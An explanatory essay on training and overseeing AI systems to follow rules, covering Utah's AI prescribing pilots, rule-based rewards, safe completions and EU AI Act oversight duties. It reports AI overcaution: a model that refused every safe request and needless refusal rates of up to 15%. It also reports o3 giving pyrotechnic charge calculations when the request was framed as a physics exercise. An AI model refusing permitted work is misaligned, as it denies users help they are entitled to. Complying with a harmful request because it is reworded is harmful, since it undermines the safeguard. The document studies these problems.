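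Accounts of Nolla's AI prescribing pilot in Utah differ on how many physicians review prescriptions and how often. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) cites a post in which the company promises that two physicians will independently approve each early prescription. In the last stage, a physician will review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes review by one physician at the start and review of a weekly sample at the end. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must sign any change to that protocol.

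The company says it needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. The first two are weaker tests than they sound. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be up to 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could be up to 0.6%. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so the AI could often choose the wrong one without failing the adverse-event test.

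Physicians may also agree with the AI too readily if they see its choice before making their own. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the physician team overseeing the pilot, so the reviewers aren't independent of the company. Planting cases with a known wrong prescription would show how often the reviewers catch errors.

The last stage in the company's account is sensible because it combines a sample with targeted review of cases where something went wrong. It would still be slow to find a rare fault. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one was unsuitable, a random 10% sample would include an unsuitable prescription about once every ten months. The pilot runs for twelve months, and the first two stages take at least three, which leaves at most nine for the last stage.

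In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state pointed out in its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In the next phase, Doctronic will check 10% of them.

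## Can raters make a model follow rules?

Utah can require physicians to check a sample of an AI's prescriptions, but the AI also has to comply in the cases nobody checks. Compliance here means following the provider's written rules and the law, including rules about when to refuse. Raters can teach a model to refuse by preferring refusals to harmful answers, but teaching it exactly when to refuse is much harder.

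A preference label doesn't record which rule decided it. Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car. One reply gives detailed instructions, while the other apologizes, declines and suggests a locksmith. The rater prefers the second because the company forbids detailed help with break-ins. A reward model can fit that label by favoring refusals, apologies, short replies or mentions of locksmiths, and only other labeled pairs of replies can show which of these mattered.

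Rare situations may never get those other pairs. The 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would contain about three examples of a situation that comes up once in 10,000 prompts. When a company changes a rule, some of its old labels also become wrong, and the data doesn't show which ones.

Raters also fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe OpenAI raters who preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries. They warn that vague instructions can also make a model overcautious or judgmental.

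### A model that refused every safe request

Mu and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen even with experienced raters. The raters had labeled similar prompts for months and had detailed guidelines. For each prompt, they collected four answers and scored them from 1 to 7. When the model should have refused, a short, polite refusal earned a 7, a wordy or judgmental one earned less, and an answer with forbidden content earned a 1.

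The first model trained on these scores refused every safe request in the test set. The instructions called for varied answers but didn't specify how many safe prompts needed a low-scoring refusal among their answers. Only a third had one, so the data contained three times as many high-scoring refusals as low-scoring ones. Although these safety labels made up only 1% of its training data, the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer.

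Even if every one of those labels was correct, the mix of examples was faulty. Mu and colleagues audited a sample of labels every week but found the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished. They repaired the data by taking refusals from a list of about 50 and adding one to the poor answers for every safe prompt. A second model trained on the repaired data no longer refused everything.

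### Breaking a rule into yes-or-no statements

Their alternative, rule-based rewards, keeps the rules out of the preference data. The researchers first decide whether each category of request should get an answer, a brief refusal or, for self-harm, a more sympathetic one. They then break the rules for each kind of response into true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A model grader estimates the probability that each statement is true.

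The total reward adds these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned only from judgments of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here *φ<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that statement *i* is true and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. Suppose a request calls for a refusal, and the weights are 1.5 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −2 for complying. The numbers in this example are invented.

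| Reply | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.91 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Full answer | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The helpfulness score alone would favor the full answer. With the rules added, the polite refusal wins and the full answer comes last.

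Nobody has to guess the weights. The written rules determine which of two replies should rank higher, and a small program adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - (R_{\text{better}} - R_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

The loss is zero when the better reply scores at least 1 higher than the other. In the example, the polite refusal scores 0.81 higher than the judgmental one, so the loss on that pair is 0.19 and the program would probably increase the penalty for judgmental language.

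For this step, a language model wrote four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. Each kind of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes. People labeled just 518 replies, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. But the method needs a capable grader, since the largest one they tried judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

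### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

Mu and colleagues compared three large models: one trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on the repaired human safety labels, and one trained with rule-based rewards. Members of the team judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The last column comes from a separate test that used 790 unsafe prompts from public conversations and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

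| Training | Unsafe answers, judged by people | Needless refusals, judged by people | Unsafe answers, judged by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| Human safety labels | 0% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The rules eliminated most of the needless refusals, but the model trained on human labels gave fewer unsafe answers. The paper combines the two human-judged rates into a single score that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The model trained with rule-based rewards scores 97.1, the model with no safety training 95.8, and the model trained on human labels 91.7. A company that considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human-labeled model. But most products receive far more safe requests than unsafe ones, so a 15% rate of needless refusals would affect a lot of people.

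The comparison may also be a little unfair to raters, because the repair to their data was crude and a better mix of examples might have reduced the refusals further. In a test on smaller models, adding the rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points, so a company can use both rules and human labels.

This is good evidence that written rules work when they can be broken down into statements that are easy to judge. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be harder to apply to something like essay quality. They suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for the rest.

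### From refusals to safe completions

Deciding whether to refuse based only on the request also causes problems, because the same question can be innocent or dangerous. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that OpenAI's o3 gave full calculations for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like a physics exercise. It refused when the user asked how to do it, although both requests were for the same information.

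OpenAI therefore changed what it rewarded when it trained GPT-5. Under the new method, called safe completions, one score from 0 to 1 measures how well the answer follows the safety rules (*s*), and another measures how helpful it is (*h*). An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering a safer alternative. The reward multiplies the two scores:

$$r = h \times s$$

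Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. OpenAI's rules allow a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a usable guide. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable guide | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Broad overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

With multiplication, unlike a weighted sum, an answer with a safety score of zero earns no reward, however helpful it is. Multiplication also rewards the model for doing better than a bare refusal, which users tend to dislike. But an answer with a minor violation can still score higher than one that follows the rules if the violation makes it helpful enough, as the last row shows. The reward discourages violations in proportion to their harm but doesn't strictly require the model to follow the rules.

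Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment that changed only the safety training also found an improvement on ambiguous requests. Safety was about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Across all malicious requests, the safe answers became more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale.

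GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were usually less harmful than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the new method's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and refusal training's in 30%. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's rules, so their ratings show only that they considered the answers safe and useful. The evidence that the model followed the rules comes from a model grader. Other developers have made similar changes, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on refusals that include explanations and alternatives.

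### A rule change after 10,000 labels

OpenAI also changed its models' rules when it introduced safe completions. The models had previously refused requests that seemed to seek "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new rule restricts answers that would make harm materially easier, so it permits some general information that the old one didn't.

Suppose a company makes the same change after collecting 10,000 preference pairs. In 1,500 of them, raters compared a refusal with a general overview of a crime, and 95% of the time they followed the old rule and chose the refusal. About 1,425 labels are now suspect, only 14% of the data but all on one topic. Wu's random label reversals did little damage to accuracy because correct labels on similar pairs outweighed them. Here nearly every label on the topic favors a refusal, and by the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model would score the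 refusal about 2.9 higher than the overview.

The most direct repair is to relabel the pairs. The company can't simply reverse the labels, because some of the overviews may also contain enough detail to break the new rule. General raters take five minutes per pair and earn $1.33 for it, so relabeling the 1,500 pairs would cost about $2,000 in wages. If the company can't tell which pairs the rule affects, checking all 10,000 would take 833 hours and cost $13,300. Even then, a pair is useful only if one of its answers follows the new rule, and a model trained under the old rule may have written few such answers.

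Discarding the 1,500 pairs costs nothing more, but it leaves the reward model with no examples of the behavior the company now wants. The reward model would have to generalize from nearby topics, such as requests for weapons, where raters still prefer refusals, so the language model might well go on refusing.

Editing a written grading rule avoids the relabeling, but the company still has to test the edit. Having people judge 500 new answers, especially borderline ones, would cost about $670 at the same rate.

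| Repair | Pairs or answers people judge | Wages | Main problem left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | 10,000 | $13,300 | Few examples of the new behavior |
| Relabel affected pairs | 1,500 | $2,000 | The company has to find them |
| Discard affected pairs | 0 | $0 | No labels on the topic |
| Edit the grading rule | 500 | $670 | The grader may misread the new rule |

All four repairs still require the company to retrain the model. Editing the rule also doesn't fix an older reward model that the company still uses alongside the grader, though the edited rule can help outweigh it. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, the resulting model was safer and its rate of needless refusals was 10 percentage points lower.

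### What the EU AI Act requires

Some rules come from outside the company. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

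Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and awareness may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers accuracy and robustness. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a model ranks job applicants, recruiters approve most of its rankings, and the company trains the model on those approvals. Any bias the recruiters miss becomes training data. The article doesn't specify whether "continue to learn" includes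 training a new version every few months, but the risk is the same. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find other legal shortcomings in the article's robustness rules.

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in the law's Annex III, includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second is AI in regulated products, typically as a safety component. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and an assistant that answers refund questions would probably not count as high-risk.

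These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendment gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of those standards had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Raposo, who considers the law too demanding, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

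One part of the amendment already affects how companies train models to refuse. Since December 2, 2026, the law has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system not intended for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with filters and abuse detection. The safeguards have to "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the output, so a provider needs evidence about what its system produces, and showing that raters preferred refusals wouldn't be enough.

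### Does mandatory review protect anyone?

Laws that require human oversight assume that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents and concluded that little evidence supports this assumption. Of the 41 documents, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasized human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement.

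Green argues that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, believed matches from a facial recognition system three times as often as they should have. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output don't eliminate automation bias. The poor results of the Claude Code testers and the physicians suggest that it is no easier to tell when a language model is wrong.

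Green thinks a worse problem is that the requirement makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, another researcher, Johannes Walter, warns that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

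Green would instead require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before an agency could use the algorithm.

The main reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. It makes someone responsible for a decision and gives the person affected somewhere to appeal. Green discusses scholars who argue that justice in individual cases requires human judgment, and that automated decisions threaten due process when people can't inspect or challenge them. Twelve of the laws in the survey let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision.

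Green answers that appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, that many of them lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that the reviewer may not decide any better. The last objection seems weaker for appeals than for routine approval, because the person appealing can supply facts the system never had, such as a guest's booking terms. The other objections are harder to answer, since a guest who doesn't know her terms won't realize she has anything to appeal.

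The argument about responsibility also depends on who is given that responsibility. A support worker with a queue of drafts can correct one refund but can't withdraw the model. Article 14 partly answers Green's objection by giving overseers the power to stop a system and requiring providers to build the means to do so. It would answer it more fully if regulators interpreted "effectively" to require a measured catch rate, for example from planted errors. Without that requirement, a company could satisfy much of the article with a stop button and a training course.

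### The parts of compliance that need people

Someone with authority has to set the rules before a rater or a grader can apply them consistently. That includes deciding how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one unsafe answer, and whether a mental health chatbot should keep reminding users that it is an AI, a question on which the psychiatrists disagreed.

People also have to test the grader on borderline requests, and test it again whenever a rule changes. In Mu and colleagues' data, human labels matched only 85% of the automatic decisions that a prompt was safe to answer. A grader can apply the rules for safe requests perfectly and still reward the wrong reply if the request belonged in another category. People must also hear appeals and decide when to withdraw a model.

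An automated grader that has passed those tests can check millions of replies for a forbidden promise, a missing warning or a judgmental refusal, and can score new answers after a rule change. Having a person approve every reply is worthwhile mainly for decisions such as large payments or prescriptions, where the reviewer can consult other records and a mistake is hard to undo.
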